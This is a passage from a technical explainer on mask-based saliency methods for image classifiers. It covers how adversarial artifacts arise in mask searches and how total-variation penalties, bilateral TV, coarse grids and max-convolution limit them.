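Blurring a region also avoids the visible boundary left by replacing it with black or grey. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* notes that convolutional networks treat such boundaries as salient features.

A mask that blends in a blurred copy can still create new patterns where the photograph already has texture. For example, stripes with brightness 110 and 90 blur to a uniform 100. If the mask replaces every second bright stripe with the blur, the sequence becomes 110, 90, 100, 90, which is a coarser pattern than the original. Flat areas next to a strong edge are vulnerable too, because the blur carries colour across the edge. Fong and Vedaldi's strongest blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, so the blurred copy can differ noticeably from the original up to about 20 pixels from an edge. The swirls in their cup picture run along the rim, where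 such differences can occur. However, their search also used constant and noise references, so we cannot tell from the picture which reference produced the swirls.

### Why small changes add up in real networks

The example assumed that small effects simply add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this is roughly what happens in neural networks, and that it explains why they are so easy to fool. For a linear score with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $\bar{w}$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

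$$\epsilon\,\bar{w}\,n$$

The largest change to any single input is still $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately choose components that behave almost linearly, such as ReLUs (units that pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero), because they make networks easier to train. Earlier researchers had instead attributed networks' sensitivity to such small changes to their extreme nonlinearity.

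They tested this with a one-step attack that changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of its gradient. If networks were highly nonlinear, the gradient at the original image should be a poor guide to the output after the step. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. These are small models from 2014, and the changes were sometimes visible, since $\epsilon$ for the digits was a quarter of the full brightness range.

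Random changes were far less effective, as in the 50,176-pixel example. Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect on a linear score. They also trained digit classifiers on noisy images to see whether this would make them resist the attack. The attack still fooled these networks on 86.2% or 90.4% of images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally.

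Even an untrained network can have this weakness. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. The proof does not cover the convolutional networks and transformers that people usually want to explain, but it makes it less plausible that bad training data alone causes adversarial examples.

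Some attacks succeed by changing only a few pixels, or even one, which adding up many small effects cannot explain. *Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) offers network depth as an explanation. The Jacobian is the table of slopes that relates every output of a network to every input. In a deep network it is a product of one such table per layer, so its effect in some directions can grow exponentially with depth. If every layer amplified a particular change by a factor of 1.2, the change would be about 32 times as large after 19 layers and about 9,100 times as large after 50. A mask search that found such a direction would need to change very few pixels.

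Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with their inner-layer penalty. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the largest region their attack highlighted missed the object 48% of the time, compared with 57% for DeepFool, a standard attack without such a penalty. Both figures use the same rule for turning maps into boxes. But DeepFool differs in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much of the improvement comes from limiting growth with depth.

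### Where the fine pattern comes from

Real gradients are often grainy, partly because of the way networks shrink images as they process them. A very sensitive network could still have a smooth gradient, with large areas of pixels all pushing the score the same way, and then even a free mask would tend to form blobs.

A strided convolution shrinks an image by applying a filter only at some positions, such as every second one. The April 2026 paper *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* explains that backpropagation inserts zeros between the gradient values on the convolution's coarse output grid and then filters the result, which can leave a periodic pattern. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves along a row of pixels two at a time. Every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter,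 and the pixels in between fall under only one. Even if the gradient on the coarse grid is 1 everywhere, the gradient on the pixels is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on.

Max-pooling is another way to shrink an image. It divides a layer's output into small windows and passes on only the largest value in each. During backpropagation, that value receives the whole gradient and the others in the window receive zero. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a clear checkerboard in the gradients at max-pooling layers of ResNet50, a convolutional network. The share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each of these layers, even in an untrained copy of the network, so the pattern cannot be something the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window, greatly reduced the effect.

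Muzellec and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of the gradient. The smoothed gradient was almost as good as the original at predicting how the score responds to changes in the image. It also gave better explanations by the usual measure, the insertion score minus the deletion score, which rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient map on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. They conclude that the fine detail is noise.

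Backpropagation computes exact slopes, so the checkerboard pattern in the gradient is a real property of the network, although it holds only for small changes. Suppose a max-pooling window contains the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the 0.9 by 0.05 lowers the output by 0.05, and lowering any of the others does nothing. But lowering the 0.9 by 0.5 lowers the output by only 0.1, because the 0.8 is then the maximum. These slopes are a poor guide to the effect of large changes, and most small changes don't line up with them. But a mask search follows the slopes, multiplied by $x-r$, and computes new ones at every step. It can therefore exploit fine detail that would hardly matter for a change chosen without following the slopes.

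Gradients are also rough for a purely mathematical reason. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes the score as a sum of waves over the space of possible inputs. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, so the fastest waves dominate. A ripple with a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1,000 has slopes as steep as 10 but changes the score by at most 0.02. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of this and shows that perturbing the input suppresses high frequencies instead. These frequencies describe how abruptly the score changes as the input changes, not how fine a pattern in the image is, though both can make a gradient map look grainy.

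Vision transformers have a related problem. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same learned filters to each one, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. The squares don't overlap, so coverage is even, but the gradient in every square is a mixture of the same filters. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a visible grid of patches in gradient-based maps for this network and traced it to this first step. In August 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?* reported a fine texture aligned with the attention windows of Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows, based on visual inspection rather than measurement. Muzellec and colleagues found that their filter also helped on a vision transformer, but less than on convolutional networks, and suspect that a different mechanism is at work in the transformer.

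All this evidence concerns gradient maps. Free masks on transformers should show traces of the same grids, since the gradient drives every step of the search, but that is still a prediction.

### Deletion and preservation searches

A linear classifier is equally exposed in both kinds of search. If the mask keeps a share $m_i$ of each pixel, the score is $f(r)+\sum_i m_i a_i$, and the preservation objective becomes

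$$-f(r)+\sum_i m_i\,(\lambda-a_i)$$

The best mask keeps exactly the pixels whose $a_i$ exceeds $\lambda$. The deletion search removes the same pixels if it uses the same reference and penalty. Any difference between the two sets of pixels must therefore come from the nonlinearity of real networks.

In practice, deletion searches seem more prone to adversarial artifacts, although a preservation mask can still produce a fooling image. To lower the score of one class out of 1,000, a mask only has to stop the network recognising something, and there are many ways to do that. Raising the score of a particular class from a blurred or grey image takes structure that suits that class. As with the photograph of seals, a deletion mask also has to remove all the evidence for the class, while a preservation mask only needs to keep enough of it. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*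 describes a search of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using a 7 by 7 grid, for small regions that were enough for at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, even when the regions could share no more than one grid cell. Removing the evidence in these photographs means damaging every such region, which makes a small scattered pattern a better solution by comparison.

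According to the same review, the group's earlier search optimized only for deletion and tended to "break" important features without covering them, so its masks did well on the deletion score and poorly on the insertion score. The successor, iGOS++, also requires the marked pixels to produce a high score on their own. The insertion score rose from 66% to 73% on a 7 by 7 grid, and from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and full resolution. We would expect this larger gain for finer masks if the earlier search had been exploiting their extra freedom, but iGOS++ also introduced a new smoothness penalty, which probably contributed.

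*What Pixels Are Enough?* describes a preservation search with a full-resolution mask and no smoothness penalty. On the vision transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, the search mostly produced compact masks on the objects. Five runs with different random seeds gave similar masks, with an average correlation of about 0.84 on both networks. So optimizing a free mask does not always produce scattered patterns. But this search also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the masked image and keeps changing the replacement content, so the compact masks cannot be attributed to the preservation objective alone. Agreement between runs also does not prove that a mask is free of artifacts, because every run uses the same network and could exploit the same weakness.

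### Where the linear picture fails

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling are made up of many linear pieces, each with its own slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a method that finds every piece along a straight line between two images. They applied it to small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, following the line from an image to a version altered by Goodfellow and colleagues' attack.

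The line between the two images crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. If the linear account were strictly true, both images would lie on the same piece. The slopes of the pieces also differed. On average, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

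A mask search depends less on linearity than a one-step attack does, because it measures the slopes again after every step. Each slope only has to hold for one step, and the search can keep lowering the score as it moves from one linear piece to the next. The exact solution for the linear classifier therefore describes each step better than it predicts the final mask.

The linear picture's failure matters more when whole objects are deleted. In the 50,176-pixel example, the effect of deleting the object is the sum of the effects of its pixels, and many of them cancel. A real network responds to shapes and parts, so removing all the pixels of an object together can have a far larger effect than their separate slopes suggest. In Fong and Vedaldi's pickup truck test, blurring a plain box lowered the probability from 0.717 to 0.018. This is a fall of about 4.9 in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$,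 which correspond to the target's lead in the two-class example. There, deleting the invented object lowered the lead by only 2.0, while the scattered mask lowered it by 5.0. On a photograph like this one, deleting the right region may work about as well as a scattered pattern, provided that the region is small enough and the search finds it. Gradient descent may not find it, because its first steps depend on the slopes of single pixels in the intact photograph, which do not yet reflect the effect of removing the whole object.

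## Total-variation penalties

Unlike the size penalty, a total variation (TV) penalty is higher for scattered pixels than for a compact region, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi argue that a mask with a simple, regular structure cannot be fitted closely to a network's quirks, and they add this term to the deletion objective:

$$\lambda_2\sum_{u}\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

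Here $\nabla m(u)$ contains two differences, between the mask value at pixel $u$ and the values of its neighbours to the right and below. For a pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the sum is

$$\sum_{i,j}\Big(|m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1}|^\beta+|m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j}|^\beta\Big)$$

so every pair of neighbours counts once. The weight $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how much more a large difference costs than a small one. Fong and Vedaldi's defaults are $\lambda_1=10^{-4}$ for the size penalty, $\lambda_2=10^{-2}$ and $\beta=3$.

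Suppose a full-resolution mask completely deletes 5,018 pixels, a tenth of the image, and no two of them touch. Each deleted pixel differs by 1 from its four neighbours, so the TV sum is $4 \times 5{,}018 = 20{,}072$. A 71 by 71 square has almost the same area (5,041 pixels), but the mask values change only at its boundary, so the sum is $4 \times 71 = 284$. The exponent does not affect either sum because every jump is exactly 1.

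At $\lambda_2=0.01$, the scattered mask has a TV penalty of about 201 and the square has one of 2.84. Since a class probability can fall by at most 1, neither mask could lower the objective. A sharp square can lower it on the coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells for which Fong and Vedaldi chose this weight. On that grid, a square of 9 by 9 cells, covering 72 by 72 pixels, has a TV penalty of 0.36 and a size penalty of only 0.008.

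### A pull towards the neighbours

The gradient of the penalty shows how it acts during the search. With $\beta=2$, the slope of the whole objective at a pixel $i$ away from the image border is

$$g_i-\lambda_1+8\lambda_2\,(m_i-\bar m_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the effect of the mask value on the class score, as before, and $\bar m_i$ is the average of the four neighbouring mask values. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the last term pulls each value towards the average of its neighbours.

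With the default weights, a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 and a $g_i$ of 0.003 can move either way, depending on its neighbours. If they are all at 1, the TV term contributes −0.04, which is much larger in magnitude than $g_i$, and the mask value rises back towards 1. If they are also at 0.5, the TV term is zero and the value falls, because $g_i$ is larger than $\lambda_1$. If they are at 0, the TV term is +0.04 and the value falls quickly. It would fall even if $g_i$ were −0.003, meaning that deleting the pixel raises the class score.

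The penalty therefore fills holes as well as removing dots. In the earlier example with 50,176 pixels, 40% of the object's pixels raised the score when deleted, and a TV penalty would tend to delete them along with the rest. A smooth mask can show which region matters, but it is a poor guide to how much each pixel in it matters.

### The exponent and faint patterns

The exponent determines how the pull changes as neighbouring values approach each other. For a pixel that differs from all four neighbours by the same amount, the pull before weighting is:

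| Difference from neighbours | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

A total-variation penalty with an exponent of 1 resists a faint dot as much as a strong one, but with an exponent of 3 it barely resists a faint dot. At the higher exponent, a search that starts from a uniform mask can therefore begin to form a fine pattern before the penalty has any noticeable effect.

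A checkerboard shows the same thing over a whole image. If a full-resolution mask alternates between 1 and 0.9, all 99,904 pairs of neighbours differ by 0.1. These are the penalties after multiplying by $\lambda_2=0.01$:

| Checkerboard | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between 1 and 0.9 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternating between 1 and 0.95 | 50.0 | 2.5 | 0.12 |

The penalty on the stronger checkerboard is 100 times smaller at $\beta=3$ than at $\beta=1$. Halving the checkerboard's strength divides the penalty by eight at $\beta=3$, but only by two at $\beta=1$.

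In the 50,176-pixel example, a TV penalty with a high exponent makes the artifact fainter but doesn't remove it. Replacing 10% of every helpful pixel had lowered the objective from 0.88 to 0.30. If the helpful pixels form a checkerboard, adding the TV penalty at $\beta=3$ raises the total for that mask to 1.30, which is worse than leaving the image alone. But a fainter checkerboard that replaces 5% of each helpful pixel has a total of about 0.63, which is still better than leaving the image alone. At $\beta=2$, the best checkerboard replaces only about 0.1% of each helpful pixel and improves the total by 0.002. At $\beta=1$, no checkerboard improves the total.

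Fong and Vedaldi used $\beta=3$ for both of their artifact pictures. A high exponent increases the penalty on sharp jumps relative to faint ones, which may help explain how the swirls on the cup survived. It explains the sharp marks in the sky of the pole picture less well.

A high exponent also favours masks with soft edges. If the mask value goes from 1 to 0 in five equal steps instead of one, the penalty along that line is unchanged at $\beta=1$ but falls to 1/25 of its value at $\beta=3$. The 71 by 71 square would then have a penalty of roughly 0.11 instead of 2.84. So a blurry boundary in a mask optimized with a high exponent does not mean that the network's evidence fades out gradually.

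### What happens without the penalty

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of the TV term by removing it from I-GOS, their search based on averaged gradients. They kept the other safeguards, including the blurred reference and the random noise. They averaged the scores over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with VGG19 as the classifier.

| Mask resolution | TV term | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
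|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | yes | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| 224 by 224 | no | 0.0308 | 0.3712 |
| 28 by 28 | yes | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| 28 by 28 | no | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |

Without the penalty, the deletion score improved slightly at both resolutions, but the insertion score fell by 29% at full resolution and by 9% on the coarse grid.

One would expect this combination from adversarial artifacts. Pixels that contain real evidence should do well on both tests. If the search chose pixels only because changing them disrupts the prediction, they do well on deletion but contribute little when revealed, which lowers the insertion score.

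However, artifacts may not explain all of the loss at full resolution. Scattered pixels give the network little context even when they all lie on the right object. Qi and colleagues similarly note that coarse masks get higher insertion scores because each step reveals a larger piece of the image. Removing the TV term presumably makes masks more scattered, which would lower the insertion score even if every marked pixel were real evidence. The ablation shows that smooth masks identify regions that support the class better, but it cannot separate the effect of fewer artifacts from the effect of more context.

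Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a setting in which tuning the TV weight was not enough. They trained a second network to produce masks for a ResNet50 classifier instead of optimizing a mask for each photograph, and used a TV penalty with $\beta=2$. They tried TV weights from 0 to 0.05 with different size penalties. When they trained the masking network only to delete evidence from a fixed classifier, its masks located objects very poorly even with the best weights. The results improved when they kept retraining the classifier on masked images, and for one such model the best TV weight was zero. Smoothness presumably matters less in this case because a classifier that keeps learning from masked images is harder to fool with them. However, Phang and colleagues note that the resulting masks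 show what any of a range of classifiers could use rather than what one particular classifier uses.

### Small objects

A TV penalty is larger per deleted pixel for small regions than for large ones. A square with sides of $s$ pixels has $s^2$ pixels and a boundary of $4s$, so the TV sum per deleted pixel is $4/s$. That is 0.06 for the 71 by 71 square, 0.5 for an 8 by 8 square and 4 for a single pixel.

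Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method did not produce useful masks for very small objects, and blamed the size and TV penalties. They saw this in a pointing test on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. Their masks pointed to the right object 37.5% of the time, while sliding a blurred 35-pixel-wide disc over the image reached 45.4%. The disc's size is fixed, so the penalties can't shrink it or smooth it away.

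The penalties may not be the only cause. For this test, Fong and Vedaldi raised $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 and lowered $\beta$ to 2. If the other settings stayed at their defaults, completely deleting one cell of the coarse grid (8 by 8 pixels) added 0.041 to the objective. If a confident prediction depended on that cell, the drop in its score could easily outweigh this increase. But the method enlarges and blurs the mask before applying it, so a single fully deleted cell ends up only about 30% deleted at its centre. A small object could therefore survive even at a low TV weight, because the mask cannot remove it cleanly.

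### Masks that drift into corners

Too much smoothing can also move a mask away from the evidence. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) optimize a sequence of masks that leads from the original photograph to a blurred copy. On a photograph of a dog, strong smoothing pushed the highlighted region into a corner of the image. The region still included enough of the dog's head to keep the classification, but its peak was misleadingly in front of the nose.

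They attribute this to the lower total variation in a corner, where three quarters of the mask's gradient lies outside the image. The TV formula has the same bias, since it counts only pairs of neighbours inside the image. The 71 by 71 square has a TV sum of 284 in the middle of the image, 213 against one side and 142 in a corner. If two positions change the class score about equally well, the penalty favours the one in the corner.

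Sagemüller and Verdier smoothed their masks with a Gaussian filter after each step instead of using a TV penalty, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about TV. Still, the effect they found was large. On 100 photographs from another collection, VOC 2007, one variant of their method pointed to the right object 52.4% of the time, while always pointing to the centre of the image would have scored 71.4%. Suppressing mask values near the border raised the accuracy to 76.4%, but it also prevents the method from properly locating objects at the border.

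They also say that there is no way to know in advance how smooth a mask needs to be, but suggest looking at the scores. For a variant that optimizes two sequences at once, weak smoothing produced a separate group of results with suspiciously high scores. This group disappeared once the filter was 5 pixels wide, and pointing accuracy peaked at 7. The scores might therefore help people choose a filter when nobody has marked the objects in the photographs. However, before they corrected for the border effect, another variant became steadily less accurate with more smoothing, so the method can fail if masks drift into corners.

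### Weights without a common unit

The full objective is a weighted sum of a class score, an area and a measure of roughness. Fong and colleagues object that these quantities are not commensurate, and that different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. If one mask lowers the probability by 0.05 more than another but is slightly less smooth, which is better depends only on the chosen weights.

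The weights that balance the three terms also depend on the resolution of the mask. If the same smooth mask is drawn with twice as many pixels in each direction, the class score stays about the same and the size penalty quadruples. The TV sum doubles at $\beta=1$, stays the same at $\beta=2$ and halves at $\beta=3$.

Published weights are also hard to compare. Qi and colleagues used weights of 1 for size and 20 for TV on the 28 by 28 grid, while Fong and Vedaldi used 0.0001 and 0.01. Qi and colleagues presumably averaged over the mask instead of summing. With a sum, deleting a single cell would add 1 to the objective, as much as the largest possible fall in probability.

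Even with the same formula, the best weights depend on the optimizer. Qi and colleagues ran both their own search and the 2017 search on the coarse grid with three pairs of weights, and measured the insertion scores:

| Size weight | TV weight | Insertion score, I-GOS | Insertion score, 2017 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5418 | 0.5335 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5624 | 0.5307 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.5701 | 0.5207 |

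Stronger penalties improved the masks from I-GOS and made those from the older search slightly worse. Because both weights increased together, these results don't show which penalty was responsible. The deletion scores got worse for both searches, so tuning the weights on that score alone would have favored the weakest penalties.

### Bilateral total variation

An ordinary TV penalty is the same wherever the mask changes, even along the outline of an object, where a sharp change would make sense. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020), in *iGOS++*, relax it there with a version called bilateral TV:

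$$\sum_{u} e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

The new factor depends on how much the photograph $x$ itself changes at pixel $u$. In an area of constant colour the factor is 1, which gives the ordinary penalty. At a strong edge it is close to 0, so the mask can change there with little penalty. As *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* explains, this weighting discourages the mask from varying within a single part of an object and helps prevent scattered masks at high resolution.

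Bilateral TV should solve the problem of small objects for a small bird against a clear sky. A mask that cuts out a bird of 8 by 8 pixels has an ordinary TV sum of 32 but a bilateral TV sum of almost zero, because the mask changes only where the photograph does. Sharp marks in the empty sky, like those beside the pole, would still incur the full penalty. Since following the bird's outline adds little penalty, moving the mask into a corner also reduces the penalty less, although corners still lower it in areas of constant colour. *iGOS++* reports no separate test of small objects or corners.

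The value of $\sigma$ limits the protection that bilateral TV provides. Khorram and colleagues use $\sigma=0.01$ and $\beta=2$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring pixels reduces the penalty to 37%, and a difference of 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, reduces it to 2%. Grass, fur and gravel usually vary by more than that, so the penalty would hardly constrain the mask there. These are also the areas where a mask can create new patterns with a blurred reference. The two safeguards complement each other better in flat areas next to a strong edge, where a blurred reference allows new patterns but bilateral TV still applies.

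Khorram and colleagues tested their method with and without the new penalty on ResNet50:

| Mask resolution | Bilateral TV | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | yes | 0.0328 | 0.7261 |
| 224 by 224 | no | 0.0245 | 0.6742 |
| 28 by 28 | yes | 0.0929 | 0.7284 |
| 28 by 28 | no | 0.0813 | 0.6825 |

As with ordinary TV, removing the penalty improved the deletion score and lowered the insertion score. At full resolution, the insertion score fell by 0.052, about a third of the loss in the I-GOS ablation. The two ablations used different networks, but the drop was probably smaller because iGOS++ also requires the marked pixels to produce a high class score on their own, which already rules out many artifacts. In an example on Khorram and colleagues' poster, revealing the top 6% of pixels gave a confidence of 99.2% with the iGOS++ mask and 1.4% with the I-GOS mask,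 even though I-GOS includes an ordinary TV penalty.

The ablation does not include ordinary TV, so it shows that iGOS++ benefits from a smoothness penalty but not that bilateral TV is better than ordinary TV. Khorram and colleagues compare the two only by eye, on a photograph of a tiger beetle.

Bilateral TV leaves the problem of incommensurate weights unsolved and adds another value to choose, $\sigma$. Khorram and colleagues set the TV weight to 20 and the size weight to 10 at full resolution, but lowered the size weight to 1 on coarser grids. With bilateral TV, as with Kuriabov and colleagues' edge-based penalty, a mask may follow an object's outline only because the penalty steers it there.

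## Low-resolution and smooth-by-construction masks

A TV penalty discourages fine patterns, but the optimized mask can still contain one if it lowers the class score enough. The alternative is to restrict the search to masks too coarse or too smooth to contain fine patterns. The simplest method is to optimize the mask on a coarse grid and upsample it to the size of the image. For GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi used a grid of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged it eightfold, so the search had 784 free values instead of 50,176. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes upsampling as common practice, with grids of 28 by 28 or even 7 by 7 cells.

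### One gradient for 64 pixels

In the plainest version, each cell sets the mask value for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The effect of a cell on the class score is then the sum of the effects of its pixels:

$$G_k=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cell }k} g_i$$

Fong and Vedaldi also blur the enlarged mask, which turns this into a weighted sum that includes some pixels from neighbouring cells.

Summing removes most of the fine detail in the gradient. If $g_i$ is 0.002 for half of the pixels in a cell and −0.002 for the rest, $G_k$ is zero regardless of how those pixels are arranged. The periodic pattern that strided convolutions can leave in the gradient also disappears, because every cell contains the same mixture of high and low values.

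In the earlier example with 50,176 pixels, fully replacing any one pixel changes the logit by 0.002. A free mask can select only the pixels whose replacement lowers the logit, so the logit falls by 0.002 per unit of size penalty. Masking the whole object lowers it by only 0.0004 per unit, because replacing 40% of the object's pixels raises the logit. On the coarse grid, the mask must include background pixels in blocks of 64, and most of their effects cancel because their signs are random.

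| What the mask replaces | Fall in logit per unit of size penalty |
|---|---|
| Freely chosen helpful pixels | 0.002 |
| The whole object | 0.0004 |
| A typical helpful background cell | 0.0002 |
| The luckiest background cells | 0.0005 or more |

Deleting the object is now twice as efficient as deleting a typical helpful cell elsewhere, but the search can select the best cells. The object covers about 78 of the 784 cells, and about 21 of the other 706 reach 0.0005 or more by chance. With $\lambda=0.0001$ and no other penalty, the best mask deletes about 75 cells, only half of them on the object. It lowers the objective from 0.88 to 0.82, while the free mask reached 0.30. So the coarse grid removes most of the reward for artifacts, but the mask would still show part of the object surrounded by loose squares.

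A TV penalty easily suppresses these squares. At Fong and Vedaldi's default weight, an isolated cell adds 0.04 to the objective, more than any of the lucky cells could subtract. This may be why they used both safeguards.

A 7 by 7 grid protects even better. Each cell contains 1,024 pixels, so a typical helpful background cell achieves only about 0.00005 per unit, and even the most helpful one probably stays below 0.0002. Real gradients could be less favourable because the signs of neighbouring pixels are not random. If large areas of background all push the score the same way, their effects add up within a cell instead of cancelling.

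A search over only 49 cells can also do without gradients. Beam search builds up a region step by step, keeping only the most promising candidates at each step. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports using it in the search for sufficient regions described earlier. For about 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient region covering at most 20% of the image, and it was considerably better at this than I-GOS. Beam search computes no gradient, so it cannot exploit fine detail in the gradient, but it still favours any region with a high score, whatever the reason for the score.

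### Scores at different resolutions

Qi and colleagues ran the 2017 search and their own I-GOS at four resolutions on VGG19:

| Mask resolution | Deletion, 2017 search | Insertion, 2017 search | Deletion, I-GOS | Insertion, I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 0.0482 | 0.4158 | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| 112 by 112 | 0.0728 | 0.4377 | 0.0609 | 0.5153 |
| 28 by 28 | 0.1056 | 0.5335 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
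| 14 by 14 | 0.1753 | 0.5647 | 0.1213 | 0.6387 |

As the grid gets coarser, the 2017 search does worse on deletion and better on insertion. This would happen if its finest masks relied on artifacts, but resolution also affects the test. Qi and colleagues remove and reveal pixels in blocks the size of a mask cell, so each step on the 14 by 14 grid reveals a patch 16 pixels wide with its context intact. Because larger blocks raise insertion scores by themselves, the researchers warn that a score a few percentage points lower at high resolution does not necessarily mean a worse map.

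Comparing the two searches gives a rough idea of how much the block size matters. Between full resolution and 28 by 28, the insertion score rose by 0.118 for the 2017 search but only by 0.046 for I-GOS. On ResNet50, the gains were 0.060 and 0.014. Both searches reveal blocks of the same size, so the block size should help them about equally, and the 2017 search's extra gain probably comes from better masks. Some of that improvement may be due to fewer poor local optima, since the 2017 search is more prone to them.

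Leaving out the random noise that I-GOS adds to the image lowered its insertion score by 0.105 at full resolution but by only 0.007 at 28 by 28. Qi and colleagues conclude that a low resolution can be enough to avoid adversarial masks. However, removing the TV penalty in their ablation still lowered the insertion score at 28 by 28, which suggests a more cautious conclusion.

### Max-convolution

Blurring a mask smooths it but also lowers its peaks. Suppose a row of mask values contains a single 1 among zeros, and the blur uses weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels. Counting both sides, the weights add up to 4, so an ordinary blur divides by 4 and the peak falls to 0.25. The search therefore cannot fully keep a small region of the image while blurring everything around it.

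Fong and colleagues solved this in 2019 by taking the largest weighted value instead of the average. They call the operation max-convolution. If $\bar m$ is the mask that the search controls and $k$ the smoothing kernel, the mask applied to the image is

$$m(u)=\max_v\ k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

| Distance from the single 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blur | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
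| Max-convolution | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Fong and colleagues prove two properties for kernels with $k(0)=1$. First, $m$ is 1 wherever $\bar m$ is 1. Second, if the kernel is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$, meaning that it never changes by more than $K$ per pixel of distance, then neither does $m$. This is because $\bar m(v)$ is never more than 1, so each $k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$ changes by at most $K$ per pixel, and the maximum of several such functions cannot change faster than that. In the example $K$ is 0.25, so the mask cannot go from 0 to 1 in fewer than four pixels, whatever $\bar m$ is.

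A limit on steepness still allows faint, fine-grained patterns. With $K=0.1$ and a kernel that starts to fall immediately, setting every second pixel of $\bar m$ to 1 produces a mask that alternates between 1 and 0.9. This mask satisfies the limit, but its pattern is as strong as the faint artifact in the 50,176-pixel example. Fong and colleagues avoid such patterns by defining $\bar m$ on a coarser grid and using a kernel that is flat in the middle, so each cell set to 1 marks a whole disc.

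They also replace the exact maximum with a smooth version, because a true maximum passes the gradient to only one cell, much as max-pooling does:

$$\operatorname{smax}_T f=\frac{\sum_u f(u)\,e^{f(u)/T}}{\sum_u e^{f(u)/T}}$$

At very high temperatures $T$ this is the plain average, and as $T$ approaches zero it becomes the maximum. The paper uses $1/T\approx 20$, which usually gives a value close to the maximum. The proof covers only the exact version, so in practice the two properties hold approximately.

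Faint masks require another safeguard. Fong and colleagues fix the mask's area in advance instead of penalising its size. They sort all the mask values and penalise the squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, with the number of ones set by the chosen area. For an area of 10%, the list has 45,158 zeros and 5,018 ones. A mask with the value 0.1 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of about 4,516 before weighting, while a sharp mask of the right size has a penalty of zero. The L1 penalty is almost the same for both masks. The weight on the area term still has to be large, but it no longer sets the trade-off between size and the class score.

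In the pointing test on VOC 2007, these masks hit the right object 88.0% of the time with VGG16, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM and 69.6% for always pointing to the centre. To get a single point, Fong and colleagues added up four masks of different sizes and heavily blurred the sum. The result shows that the masks are usually in the right place, but it gives little evidence about their details.

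### Masks from a coordinate network or a contour

A mask can also be the output of a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the mask value there. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) trained one such network per photograph, with the desired area as an extra input. Each network has more than 260,000 weights, which is more free values than a free mask has. The mask's smoothness comes from how such networks represent functions and from a smoothing filter modelled on the 2019 method.

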